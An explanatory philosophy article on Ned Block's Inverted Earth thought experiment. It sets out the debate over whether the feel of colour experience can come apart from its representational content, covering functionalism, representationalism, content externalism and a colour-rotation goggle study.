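# The Inverted Earth Thought Experiment: Whether the Feel of Experience Can Come Apart from What It Represents

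## What are phenomenal character and representational content, and why might they be the same thing?

Inverted Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about colour vision and conscious experience. In *Inverted Earth*, the American philosopher Ned Block (1990) imagined a person who travels, wearing colour-inverting lenses, to a planet where every object has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. He used the case to argue that how an experience feels is distinct from what it represents about the world. He was arguing against functionalism, which explains mental states by their causes and effects, and representationalism, which explains the feel of an experience by its content. His argument relies on a theory of meaning that many defenders of these views accept.

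### Character, content and "qualia"

When a person looks at a ripe tomato in daylight, there is something it is like for her to see it, and this differs from what it is like to see a cucumber, or to smell the tomato with her eyes shut. Philosophers call this the phenomenal character of her experience. Nobody has a non-circular definition of it, and Block concedes that the best anyone can do is point to it. Comparing experiences helps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, someone looks at a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one. The three experiences all feel different, but seeing crimson is more like seeing vermilion than like seeing turquoise.

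The tomato experience also has representational content. It represents that there is something red and roundish in front of her, and it can be right or wrong about that. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, defines content along these lines, as a way things are that can be accurate or inaccurate. If she is hallucinating, her experience might feel exactly the same, but its content is false. Beliefs and sentences have content too. Redness is a property of the tomato, while the experience has the property of *representing* redness, which it can have without anything in the head being red.

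In everyday life, phenomenal character and representational content change together. When someone looks from a tomato to a cucumber, her experience feels different and also represents a different colour. Ordinary cases therefore cannot show whether character and content are two features that happen to occur together or one feature described in two ways, which is why philosophers rely so heavily on imaginary cases.

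The word "qualia" (singular "quale") has several meanings in this literature. In its weakest sense it means whatever properties make experiences feel as they do, and hardly anyone denies that these exist. Frank Jackson used the word for features of mental states that no amount of physical information includes. Daniel Dennett, who rejected qualia, defined them as ineffable, private and directly apprehensible. Fred Dretske counted colours as qualia, which makes them properties of objects such as tomatoes rather than of experiences. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, complains that a definition like Dennett's results from letting an opponent of qualia define the term. Block himself uses the word for features of how an experience feels that neither its content nor its functional role determines. He allows that these may turn out to be physiological states of the brain, so believing in them does not commit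 anyone to a soul or to non-physical properties. Inverted Earth is an argument that qualia in Block's sense exist.

### Twin Earth and the content of thought

Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another kind when, as Egan roughly puts it in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, there can be no difference in the first without a corresponding difference in the second. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because the picture can't change unless some pixel does. A mental feature is *narrow* if it supervenes on what is inside the subject, so that perfect internal duplicates always share it, and *wide* if such duplicates can differ in it.

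Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, supplied the standard example of a wide feature. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H2O but something with a different chemical formula, XYZ for short. Set the date at 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2, his duplicate, on Twin Earth. Putnam lets them match in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Even so, when Oscar1 uses the word "water" he is talking about H2O, and when Oscar2 uses it he is talking about XYZ. What the word refers to does not supervene on what goes on inside the speaker. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not strictly be duplicates. Philosophers usually wave this aside, since the same story works for a substance that bodies do not contain.)

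Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words. Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued for a similar conclusion about thoughts, which he held can depend on other people as well as on chemistry. His best-known example, in McKinsey's retelling, concerns a man who has long had arthritis in his ankles and becomes convinced that he now has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction rather than protesting that he meant something else by the word. In the second half of the example, his entire personal history is the same, and the only difference is that his linguistic community applies "arthritis" to a wide class of ailments of the joints, tendons, muscles and bones. In that community, the man who says "I have arthritis in my thigh" has a different belief, and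 it may well be true.

Because the man defers to the doctor's correction, he was plausibly thinking all along with the concept his community uses, even though he only half understood it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the resulting view social externalism, on which the contents of beliefs and other attitudes depend on the norms of the believer's social environment. Content externalism is the broader view that surroundings, history or language community help determine content.

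If Putnam and Burge are right, the content of at least some thoughts is wide. Their examples don't show that the *feel* of anything is wide, and Putnam stipulates that the Oscars have the same feelings. It also doesn't immediately follow that the content of perception is wide. In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, David Bain (2007) separates the claim that the colour content of thoughts is wide from the claim that the colour content of visual experiences is wide. He accepts both, but a philosopher could accept that thoughts about water and arthritis have wide content and still deny that visual experiences do.

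### Functionalism, with long arms and short

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. That role consists of what causes the state, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from bodily damage and makes people wince and want it to stop. If functionalism is right, two creatures with the same functional organisation have the same mental life, whatever they are made of.

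Block distinguishes *short-arm* functional roles, which stop at the skin, from *long-arm* roles, which include things in the world as causes and as objects of action. The short-arm role of the tomato experience runs from a pattern of stimulation at the retina, through beliefs and wishes, to movements of the hand and tongue. Its long-arm role is to be caused by red things and to be used by the subject in thinking about them and acting on them. The two Oscars have the same short-arm roles but different long-arm ones, because only one of them interacts with H2O. Long-arm roles are therefore wide in the same way as the meaning of "water", and Block uses Inverted Earth to argue against the form of functionalism that appeals to them.

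### Representationalism and what recommends it

Representationalists hold that content accounts for phenomenal character. The claim comes in two strengths, which Bain states for colour:

- Strong representationalism: colour character *is* visual colour content. Two experiences differ in colour character if and only if they differ in colour content.
- Weak representationalism: colour character supervenes on visual colour content. Two experiences that differ in character must differ in content, but experiences with different contents might still feel alike.

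Authors use the labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) uses "weak" representationalism to mean only that experiences with a sensory quality have some representational content, a claim compatible with Block's qualia.

Everyone agrees that representing red is not enough, by itself, to produce the feel of seeing red. The word "rouge" on a blackboard represents red, as does "red" in Morse code, but neither the blackboard nor the signal has any experience. Representationalists therefore add a condition on *how* a state represents. Dretske requires the representation to be sensory and part of the built-in system. Michael Tye requires it to be nonconceptual and "poised", which means roughly that it is ready to influence belief. William Lycan appeals to the state's functional role. The added condition matters less for Inverted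 Earth than one might expect, because every experience at issue there is a case of ordinary seeing.

Part of the view's appeal comes from introspection. In *The intrinsic quality of experience*, Gilbert Harman (1990) defended functionalism against the objection that people are directly aware of intrinsic features of their experience that a description of causal roles would leave out. When Eloise looks at a painting of a unicorn, she can attend to either the unicorn or the pattern of paint on the canvas. When she looks at a tree, she has no such choice, because, Harman says, she is not aware of any "mental paint". As far as she can tell, all the colours she experiences are colours of the tree and its surroundings. Harman predicts that readers who try this themselves will find nothing to attend to except features of the tree, including where it is relative to them.

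Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. If we ask the woman to describe her experience without mentioning the tomato, she will probably still describe the tomato's glossy red surface. Harman's point extends to hallucination. Suppose she hallucinates a second tomato to the right of the real one, and it looks just the same. The redness she seems to see on the right is the same property as the redness she sees on the left. If that is a property of a tomato on the left, it is natural to treat it as a property of a (non-existent) tomato on the right, and not as a property of her mind. Perhaps, then, the character of her experience consists entirely in what it represents.

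The inference from transparency to representationalism has gaps. Sundström (2020), in *Visual experience*, points out that many different claims go under the name of transparency, and that a claim about how people experience colours does not settle what the colours are properties of. Someone who thinks that experienced colours are features of the mind can accept everything Harman reports and add that vision is misleading. Tye replies that everyday experience would then be massively mistaken, which he finds incredible. Sundström objects that this reply relies on a substantial assumption about how far experience is trustworthy, which Tye does not defend. Transparency also does not favour representationalism over naive realism, the view that seeing is a direct relation to the object with no representation involved, because naive realists can accept that introspection reveals no features of the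 experience itself. Finally, the fact that nobody finds any mental paint shows that there is none only if introspection would reveal the paint if it were there.

Some philosophers think introspection does reveal features of experience itself. If the woman takes off her glasses, the edge of the tomato blurs, yet she is not tempted to think that the tomato has become fuzzy. Tim Crane thinks she is aware of a feature that belongs only to her experience. Tye replies that blurred vision gives less information about where the edge lies, so the difference is one of content. Block, borrowing Harman's phrase, maintains that "mental paint" is real and open to introspection. Still, Harman's description is hard to fault for plain colours in good light, the cases that matter on Inverted Earth. It makes representationalism natural to believe, though it falls well short of proving it.

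The other attraction is the hope of a scientific explanation of consciousness. It is hard to see how a physical account of the brain could explain what it is like to see red, but representation looks easier to explain in physical terms. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature because of an ordinary causal connection, and it may be possible to explain the content of a visual state by building up from such connections. If phenomenal character is a kind of content, then a naturalistic theory of content, one that appeals only to causes, functions and history, would also explain character. Dretske, Lycan and Tye all aimed for an explanation of this kind.

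Reducing phenomenal character to representational content would help materialists explain after-images. Suppose Bertie sees a green after-image when a red flash bulb goes off. Nothing in the room is green, and presumably nothing in his skull is either. Representationalists say his experience represents a green blob that does not exist, much as a person may think about Pegasus. Materialists then don't have to account for a green object, which might otherwise seem to be non-physical. The explanation would be circular, however, if content itself depended on consciousness, as Terry Horgan and others in the "phenomenal intentionality" movement believe. Anyone who wants to reduce character to content therefore needs a theory of content that does not assume consciousness.

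Most of the available theories of that sort appeal to factors outside the head, either what causes a state or how it came about. On the strong view, character is content, so if the content of perception is wide, character is wide too. Two people who match molecule for molecule could then differ in what it is like to be them. Dretske and Lycan both accepted and defended this consequence.

### Three theories of content in one schema

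What makes a brain state represent red, and not green or nothing at all? Bain fits three answers into a single schema, which in slightly simplified form reads:

> State S represents property F if and only if, in circumstances C, S would occur when and because F is present.

The clause about circumstances allows for mistakes. If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Suppose a green apple under a red lamp put someone into the state she is usually in when she sees a tomato. The apple would then be part of what that state represents. With the clause, a state represents what causes it in circumstances C, so a cause outside C can produce an error. The word "because" rules out coincidence, as when a state occurs whenever something red is nearby but has no causal connection with it. The theories differ in how they specify C.

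| Theory | Circumstances C |
|---|---|
| Typical-cause | Those that are statistically normal for this subject when she has the experience |
| Teleological | Those for which the visual system of her species evolved |
| Optimal-conditions | Those in which nothing interferes with the perceptual system |

Block favours something like the typical-cause theory, which Bartlett calls causal covariation in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*. Dretske, Lycan and Ruth Millikan hold versions of the teleological theory. Some versions of that theory allow a state to get its function from learning as well as from natural selection. Tye holds the optimal-conditions theory.

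Bain gives an example of how the schema works. Suppose that in normal humans red things produce brain state R and green things produce G. Another species is very like humans, but their corneas have an extra layer that acts as an inverting lens, so in them red things produce G and green things produce R, and always have. Norm, a human, and Len, from the other species, look at a red cube in daylight. Norm is in state R and Len is in state G. All three theories still imply that both experiences represent red, because each is in the state that red things produce *in him*, whether C refers to the circumstances typical for him, those in which his species evolved, or those free of interference.

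Abe is a normal human who put on a pair of inverting lenses a moment ago. The red cube puts him into state G, as it does Len. But wearing the lenses for a moment does not change what is typical for Abe or what his species evolved to do, and the lenses interfere with his vision. So on all the theories, his experience mistakenly represents the cube as green. Len and Abe can be almost exactly alike inside and still see the cube as having different colours, which is what it means for the colour content of perception to be wide. The theories agree about Norm, Len and Abe because the three kinds of circumstances yield the same content in each man's case. They disagree once someone's typical circumstances change permanently but those of evolution and non-interference do not.

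### The inverted spectrum

In the seventeenth century, John Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and that neither would ever find out, since both would call the violet "blue". If two people's colour experiences could be inverted in this way while the people were functionally the same, functionalism would be false, but it is hard to show that this could happen. Block describes a version that takes place within one life. A person with normal colour vision has colour inverters placed behind her eyes, and red things look to her the way green things used to. In time she adapts and calls red things "red" without thinking, though she still remembers that tomatoes once looked different. Finally, she gets amnesia about the days before the inverters. She now functions as she did at the start, yet her colour experiences are arguably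 the reverse of what they were. Block thinks the adaptation stage is the most vulnerable, because so many of her responses change during it that a functionalist can ask whether the feel of seeing red changed back too. Her memory of how things used to look is some evidence that it did not, but Dennett doubts that such a memory is very reliable. The amnesia then removes even that evidence, and her experience of red may be back to normal. Block designed Inverted Earth to avoid this difficulty. The colours of the person's surroundings change, but lenses cancel the change before it reaches her brain, so she has nothing to adapt to or forget.

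## What happens to the traveller on Inverted Earth?

### The planet and the journey

Every colour on Inverted Earth is swapped for its complement, so the sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green. The inhabitants speak a language that sounds exactly like English, but the meanings of its colour words are also inverted, so "blue" means yellow and "red" means green. When two neighbours agree that the sky is "blue", they mean that it is yellow, and they are right. Someone listening to a recording of their conversation could not tell which planet it came from.

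Block does not invert black, white or grey, so snow is white and coal is black on both planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explains why he has to make this exception. Suppose every black object on Inverted Earth were white and every white object black. The shadows between the fruits in a bowl would still be dark, and the glints on a shiny pepper would still be bright. Lenses that swapped black and white would show the traveller bright shadows and dark glints, and she would know at once that something was wrong.

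Scientists knock the traveller out, put permanent colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change her body's pigments. They take her to Inverted Earth and substitute her for a counterpart whose place in life there matches hers in everything except colour. She wakes up in what looks like her own bedroom, looks out at what seems to be a blue sky, and notices no difference.

The scientists change her pigments because her body comes from Earth. Otherwise her feet, unlike everything else in the room, would have their Earthly colour, and the lenses would make them look blue-green. She takes over her counterpart's place in life because waking up in a strange house would lead her to form new habits and beliefs unrelated to colour. Her ignorance of the move matters less. In a variation mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she knows where she is and tries to speak the local language.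 Block took up this option in later papers.

The debate depends on comparing three moments: the traveller's last day on Earth, her first morning on Inverted Earth, and a day 50 years later.

| Moment | Actual colour of the sky | Light at her retinas | What she calls the sky | Is she right, according to Block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day on Earth | Blue | As from a blue sky | "Blue" | Yes |
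| First morning on Inverted Earth | Yellow | As from a blue sky | "Blue" | No, because she still means blue |
| 50 years later | Yellow | As from a blue sky | "Blue" | Yes, because she now means yellow |

On the first morning she is mistaken about the colour of almost everything, because her words and experiences still have the content they acquired on Earth, though nobody around her can tell. Block holds that this content eventually shifts to match the natives', because she has spent so long among them and the things they talk about. In his example the traveller moves at the age of 15, so she would be 65 at the last of the three moments.

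The table does not establish what looking at the sky is like for her at 65. Block gives the same-experience answer, that it is just as it was when she was a girl on Earth. On the changed-experience answer, it has become what it has always been like for a native without lenses to look at that yellow sky.

### Why she notices nothing

The cancellation is easiest to follow on a hue circle, which arranges hues by similarity and puts opposites across from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a circle with four equally spaced hues that do not look like mixtures of any others: yellow, red, blue and green. If yellow is at 0 degrees, red is at 90, blue at 180 and green at 270. Mixtures lie in between, with orange, for instance, at 45.

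A hue's complement is 180 degrees away on the colour wheel. Every object on Inverted Earth has the complement of its hue on Earth, and the lenses shift the hue of the light by another 180 degrees before it enters the eye. The two shifts add up to a full turn, so the light reaching the eye has the same hue as it would on Earth.

| Object | Hue on Earth | Hue on Inverted Earth | Hue after the lenses |
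|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 180 (blue) | 0 (yellow) | 180 (blue) |
| Grass | 270 (green) | 90 (red) | 270 (green) |
| An orange | 45 (orange) | 225 (blue-green) | 45 (orange) |
| Her feet, with new pigments | 45 (dull orange) | 225 (dull blue-green) | 45 (dull orange) |
| Her feet, with the old pigments | 45 (dull orange) | 45 (dull orange) | 225 (dull blue-green) |

A half-turn is the only rotation, apart from no rotation at all, that cancels out when repeated. If the planet had shifted every hue by 120 degrees, the lenses would have had to shift them another 240 degrees to restore the original colours.

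Because the lenses sit in front of the retina, the receptors in her eyes respond to the yellow sky as they used to respond to a blue one, and her internal processing is unchanged. The short-arm functional role of her experience is therefore the same on both planets, but its long-arm role is different, since yellow things now cause the state that blue things used to cause. If the sky has come to look different to her after 50 years, the change in long-arm role must explain why.

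### Harman's wearer, who has to adapt

Block credits the example to Harman, who had used the planet and the lenses in *Conceptual Role Semantics* (1982) to support the opposite conclusion. Harman gives a later version of the argument in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999). He holds that the content of a thought depends on how its concepts function in perception, reasoning and action, within some context that counts as normal. A person's normal context can change. Someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth and stays there will eventually be thinking about XYZ when she uses the word "water", although Harman admits that any date for the change is somewhat arbitrary.

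Harman applies the same theory to how things look. He starts with a case much like Block's version of the inverted spectrum, in which a person on Earth puts on colour-inverting lenses and learns to call ripe apples "red" although they look green to her. Harman holds that once she has adapted perfectly, the apples look red to her again, because her experience now functions as it did before she put the lenses on. A believer in qualia would expect them to go on looking green to her. Harman compares her to people who have worn lenses that turn the visual scene upside down. They find it very hard to get around at first, but report that the world tends to look the right way up again as they adapt.

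Harman then turns to Inverted Earth. He says the sky there looks yellow to the natives, since the concept they express with the word "blue" is the one they use in perceiving yellow things. He next imagines someone on the planet who has adapted perfectly to colour-inverting lenses. When she looks up, her experience has the same physical basis as that of an ordinary person on Earth looking at a blue sky, but according to Harman, the sky looks yellow to her. He holds that how a thing looks depends on the function of the experience in its normal context, not on the experience's intrinsic character or physical basis.

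Suppose that random events in outer space produce a brain in exactly the same physical state. Harman concludes that there is no non-arbitrary answer to whether it is having an experience of blue or of yellow. If we take normal life on Earth as the context, the experience is of blue, and if we take the life of an adapted lens wearer on Inverted Earth, it is of yellow. Harman accepts that what it is like to be that brain depends on which context we choose, though many readers will find this hard to believe.

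Block's traveller and Harman's wearer end up in the same situation, looking through inverting lenses at a yellow sky with their brains in the state that a blue sky produces in people on Earth, but they get there differently. Harman does not say where his wearer comes from, but she has to adapt, so the lenses must have made the planet look different to her at first. A native of Inverted Earth would fit the description. She grows up under a sky that looks yellow, puts on the lenses, sees it turn blue, and then spends years getting used to it. She has to relearn how to use words, what to expect and how to reach for things, and it's not absurd to suppose that the sky comes to look yellow again as she does.

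The traveller goes through no such relearning. If the sky comes to look yellow to her, it does so while everything from her retinas inward works as it always has. Harman's theory seems to imply that the sky will come to look yellow, because Inverted Earth seen through lenses eventually becomes her normal context. Block's version therefore isolates the claim that a change of surroundings can by itself change how things look, which Harman's version mixes with the effects of relearning. Harman offers the planet to help readers get a feel for a consequence of his theory that he concedes looks paradoxical, not as independent evidence for that claim.

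### Six days in colour-rotating goggles

Part of Harman's view makes a prediction about ordinary human beings, which David Cole spelled out in *Functionalism and Inverted Spectra* (1990). If someone's colour input is inverted and her behaviour then adapts completely, functionalism predicts that her original colour experiences will return. The inversion would count against functionalism only if it persisted after she had fully adapted. Cole expected the original experiences to return, based on experiments with upside-down images.

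Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, tried something close to this. They mounted a video camera and LCD goggles on a bicycle helmet and sealed the sides of the goggles so that the wearer saw only the screens. A laptop in a bag rotated every hue in the video by 120 degrees, so red things looked blue, blue things looked green and green things looked red. The team chose 120 degrees because it turns each of these colours into another with an equally familiar name, which made it easier to test the subjects' use of colour words.

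The only two subjects were members of the team. Rick Grush wore the equipment each day for a week, in several sessions of several hours. Justin Knoepfler wore it continuously for six days, slept in a blindfold, and showered in the dark with his eyes closed.

Colour constancy, the normal tendency of an object to seem roughly the same colour when the lighting changes, adapted quickly. Both men lost it at first. When Grush switched on the fluorescent light in his office, everything in the room changed hue, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as he turned it in his hand. Both men regained constancy within a few days. After Knoepfler took the goggles off, he found that he had lost it for normal vision, and he spent several minutes flicking a light switch in amazement while nobody else in the room saw anything unusual. His constancy returned within hours.

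Their reactions to food adapted in part. Dishes they had rated about one standard deviation above average fell to about two below when the colours rotated, and regained about half of the loss by the end. "Spinach looks a glossy, poisonous red," Knoepfler wrote in his diary. His expectations about colour shifted too. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually leave it slightly bluish, apparently to compensate for expecting bananas to be yellow. Knoepfler's settings for familiar objects were off by 3.5% saturation on average before the rotation and by about 0.5% afterwards.

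As far as either man could tell, the colours did not change back. Stop signs still looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red. Twice, late in the six days, Knoepfler panicked because everything suddenly seemed normal and he thought the equipment had stopped working. Each time he looked at his hand, saw that it was purplish, as it should be under rotation, and calmed down. Purple hands no longer seemed odd to him, though they still looked purple. The men did not fully adapt to the new colour words either. Both found it easy to pick up the green block on request, but it still felt like a quick act of translation. A standard test of interference between colour words and colours found no significant effect, though it produced usable data only for Knoepfler.

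Grush and colleagues treat this as a pilot study. The subjects knew what was being tested, the equipment removed depth cues and much of peripheral vision, and six days may be too short. Even so, the result is some evidence against Harman's comparison between colour and upside-down vision, because other kinds of visual adaptation take less than six days, and colour constancy came back within that time but the colours did not return to normal. The result does not refute Harman's main claim, which is about *perfect* adaptation. Knoepfler was still translating colour words and didn't much like the look of his food, so a functionalist can say he had not adapted enough for the old experiences to return.

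The experiment has hardly any bearing on Block's version. It tested how the brain responds to the unfamiliar input produced by wearing hue-rotating goggles on an ordinary street, whereas the traveller's input is familiar. To imitate her journey, the team would have had to shift the colours of everything around Knoepfler by 240 degrees, so that the goggles restored the original hues. He would then have noticed no colour change to record in his diary, and the experimenters could not have learned from his reports whether Block or Harman is right.

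### Does it matter whether the journey is physically possible?

Human colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and people can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. On a planet where every hue was replaced by its opposite, some bluish reds that look different on Earth would therefore become the same yellowish green, and no lens could make them look different again.

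Lighting causes more trouble, because green objects tend to look darker in reddish light. In that light, a green pepper on Inverted Earth would look darker than its red counterpart does on Earth. Brightly coloured objects also tint the things next to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a traveller who saw a normal variety of scenes and lighting would soon notice a difference. Justin Broackes goes further in *Black and White and the Inverted Spectrum* (2007). He argues that nobody could reverse yellow and blue without also reversing light and dark, because vivid yellow is light and vivid blue is dark, and that the connections of black and white with shadow and visibility make reversing light and dark impossible.

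Block replies that the case does not have to be possible for us. There could be people very much like us, with colour vision and colour sensations, whose physiology allows everything in the story. If the traveller were one of them, the argument would work for her. A functionalist could hardly accept that our colour experiences are functional states while theirs are not.

This is a reasonable answer as long as such people are possible. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, deny this, arguing that every possible space of colour qualities must be asymmetrical, so changing the physiology would not help. The encyclopedia also contains a different objection to using Inverted Earth against functionalism. Once Block appeals to imaginary creatures, his opponents may ask why he needs Inverted Earth at all. A zombie, a being that functions just like a conscious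 person but has no experience, would refute functionalism more directly and is arguably no more outlandish.

These difficulties help representationalists less than they help functionalists. To refute functionalism, Block needs the experiences that yellow things cause in the traveller to keep feeling like seeing blue, even after they acquire the whole functional role that functionalists say makes an experience feel like seeing yellow. Small differences, such as a pepper that looks too dark in reddish light, could keep the roles from matching. To refute representationalism, he needs only one experience that changes its content without changing its feel. A traveller who lived among a few muted colours of medium lightness, in steady white light, might be enough for that.

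## What exactly does the argument prove if its premises are true?

Block makes two claims about the traveller at 65: her experience of the sky has come to represent a different colour, and it feels just as it did on Earth. His argument against identifying phenomenal character with representational content needs only one further step:

1. On Earth, the traveller's experience of the sky represented blue. After 50 years on Inverted Earth, her experience of the sky represents yellow.
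2. The two experiences have the same phenomenal character.
3. If phenomenal character were the same thing as representational content, experiences with the same character would have the same content.
4. Therefore, phenomenal character is not the same thing as representational content.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 only states what identity involves, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject premise 1 or premise 2. Block draws his reasons for premise 1 from content externalism. His main reason for premise 2 is that the traveller never notices any change, and his opponents dispute whether that is enough to establish the premise.

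### The case for a shift in content

According to the typical-cause theory, what the traveller's experience of the sky represents depends on what regularly causes it. Blue things cause it until she is 15, and yellow things cause it after that. The theory doesn't specify exactly when the content changes. If her whole life counts, yellow overtakes blue when she is about 30, and if only recent years count, it does so earlier. By the time she is 65, yellow things have caused the experience for 50 of her 65 years, so under the theory it represents yellow either way.

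The traveller's deference to other speakers supports the same conclusion. Like Burge's man with arthritis, she lets the people around her correct her use of words. If a neighbour tells her that her curtains are "turquoise" rather than "blue", she accepts it. Block mentions that someone on Inverted Earth who wants yellow paint from Earth has to order "blue paint". After 50 years the traveller also orders "blue paint" when she wants to paint a picture of the sky, and a shop that sent her blue paint would have misunderstood her.

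The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an analogy that Block got from the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose the traveller learned to recognise Margaret Thatcher on Earth. On Inverted Earth she sees Thatcher's twin and thinks, "That's Margaret Thatcher." She is wrong, because she learned to recognise a different woman. But after she has spent decades watching the twin on television and arguing about her policies, her thoughts are about the twin, and they are true. This can happen without her noticing anything or changing her mind.

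The analogy makes it easier to believe that a thought can go from false to true while seeming the same to the thinker, but it is less convincing about colour. In *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*, Speaks (2007) raises the possibility that names would change their meaning on Inverted Earth while colour words would not. One reason might be that the traveller had never met Thatcher's twin, but she already knew yellow on Earth and had a word for it. Her colour concepts have to trade places with each other, which is a stranger change than attaching an old name to a new person. But Speaks thinks it is hard to explain why colour words would keep their old meanings without implying that colour-blind people mean something different by "red" from everyone else.

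Block changed the story in 1996 to deal with another objection. In the original version, the traveller doesn't know she has moved, so she can't have decided to follow her new community's linguistic customs. A critic might say that she still means what people on Earth mean, so her content never shifts. In the new version, as Bartlett reports, she knows about the journey and the lenses, and she decides to adopt the local concepts and language. People often do this. An American who moves to London can decide to use "chips" for what she used to call "fries", and from then on that is what she means by it.

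The amendment makes the shift in her *words* very plausible, but people can't choose what their visual experience represents. It may even make Block's argument slightly harder to defend. A traveller who knows about the lenses knows on her first morning that the sky is yellow, and she might well describe it as a yellow sky that looks blue, which is how people describe illusions. Block would then have to explain how the illusion wears off.

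Deference and the Thatcher example are both about thought and language, whose content might shift even if visual content does not. Premise 1 is about vision, so Block needs a reason to think that visual content shifts too. According to Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, his reason is that yellow now normally causes the traveller's experience of the sky, and the experience leads her to believe that something yellow is in front of her.

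An argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives about people with inverted spectra also applies to the traveller. By 65 she can pick ripe fruit and match paint to the sky as well as any native. If her experiences still had their old content, she would have been under an illusion about nearly every coloured thing she had seen for 50 years, and it would never have caused her any trouble. This is a reason to think that she sees the colours correctly, but not a conclusive one. Unlike her neighbours, she has inverting lenses in her eyes, and a critic may think that this is a good reason to call her experiences, and not theirs, illusory. Dretske and Tye both deny, on different grounds, that the content of her vision shifts.

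The causal argument has another gap. The colour of the sky helps cause the traveller's state, but so does the light reaching her retinas, which has been the same all along. If her state represents that light, its content doesn't shift. Macpherson mentions a general worry about whether causal theories like Tye's can explain why a state represents something at a distance and not the stimulation close to the body. Representationalists can hardly use this worry to answer Block, however. Harman's description of Eloise and the tree depends on the idea that the colours people see are colours of objects, and a representationalist who gives up that idea loses one of the best reasons for being a representationalist.

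Premise 1 is therefore very plausible for thoughts, but for experiences it depends on something like the typical-cause theory. Block doesn't have to defend that theory against philosophers who already hold it, so Bartlett treats the shift as something these philosophers stipulate when they describe the case.

### What the case does to functionalism

Long-arm functionalism says that an experience has the feel of seeing red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the subject uses it in thinking about red things and acting on them. When the traveller mows her lawn on Inverted Earth at 65, the red grass causes her experience, and she uses the experience to think about the grass and steer the mower over it. Long-arm functionalism therefore implies that looking at the lawn feels to her the way looking at a ripe tomato did on Earth. But according to premise 2, it feels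 the way looking at a green lawn did. Tomatoes on Inverted Earth are green, and her experience of one feels like seeing red even though it doesn't have the long-arm role of seeing red. If Block is right about how things feel to her, that role is neither sufficient nor necessary for the feel of seeing red.

Some of the long-arm role changes as soon as the traveller arrives, and only her thoughts need time to change. In *Qualia*, Block imagines asking people to match the sky to a set of Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples. A person on Earth picks a blue chip, while his twin on Inverted Earth, who wears inverting lenses, picks a yellow one from the same set. The traveller would also pick the yellow chip on her first morning, since the lenses affect the chip and the sky in the same way.

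Block can argue against long-arm functionalism without claiming that the content of *vision* shifts. He needs changes in what causes the traveller's experiences, what she does because of them, and what she thinks about when she has them. Dretske and Tye accept all three changes. A functionalist might object that wearing inverting lenses doesn't count as "the right circumstances". Block states the theory too schematically to rule this out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a more developed version might survive.

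Functionalists also have a reply to the inverted spectrum that they can't use against Inverted Earth. Suppose that red things cause a certain pattern of activity in one man's visual cortex, and that green things cause the same pattern in another man's. A functionalist can deny that this is enough to make red things look to the first man the way green things look to the second. He can say that the feel belongs to a larger brain state, which includes being ready to say "It's red" and to group the object with blood. The two men's larger brain states are different, so their experiences might be too. Block instead imagines twins, one of whom was fitted with inverting lenses at birth and adopted by a family on Inverted Earth. When each twin looks up at his own sky and says "How blue!", their brains can be alike down to the last molecule, even though the twin on Inverted Earth means yellow by "blue".

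The twin version doesn't require a 50-year wait for content to shift, because the adopted twin has lived on Inverted Earth since infancy. But neither twin has seen both skies, so neither can testify that they look the same. Block therefore has to assume that the feel of experience supervenes on the brain, which phenomenal externalists deny. He can avoid this assumption by using the traveller, who has seen both skies and noticed no difference. Block isn't arguing against physicalism in either version. He says the most powerful arguments for qualia presuppose that qualia supervene on the brain.

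The Inverted Earth argument does not count against short-arm functionalism. The lenses keep the short-arm role of the traveller's experience constant, so a short-arm functionalist expects the sky to feel the same to her, and Block agrees that it does.

In *Qualia*, Block anticipates that some opponents will retreat to short-arm roles or narrow content. He asks them what purely internal difference could distinguish an experience of red from an experience of green. They will naturally appeal to the subject's beliefs and desires, such as the belief that blood is red. But Block thinks someone could have colour experiences without any lasting beliefs or desires of this sort. He imagines a person raised in a room where a computer controls the colour of everything and nothing keeps its colour for more than 10 seconds, so she can never learn that any kind of thing is red. He also imagines a person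 with normal colour vision who has forgotten everything she knew about the colours of things. Red and green would presumably still look different to both of them.

These examples are effective against the idea that beliefs about blood and grass make the difference, but a short-arm functionalist can point to other differences between colour experiences. The person in the room can still tell colours apart and see that crimson is more like vermilion than like turquoise. If human colour space is as asymmetrical as it seems, each hue may have a unique place in this pattern of similarities. She may also react differently to different colours. Dennett thinks blue calms people and red excites them. Block replies that culture and experience might explain such reactions, that the research is equivocal, and that in any case there could be people much like us who don't have them.

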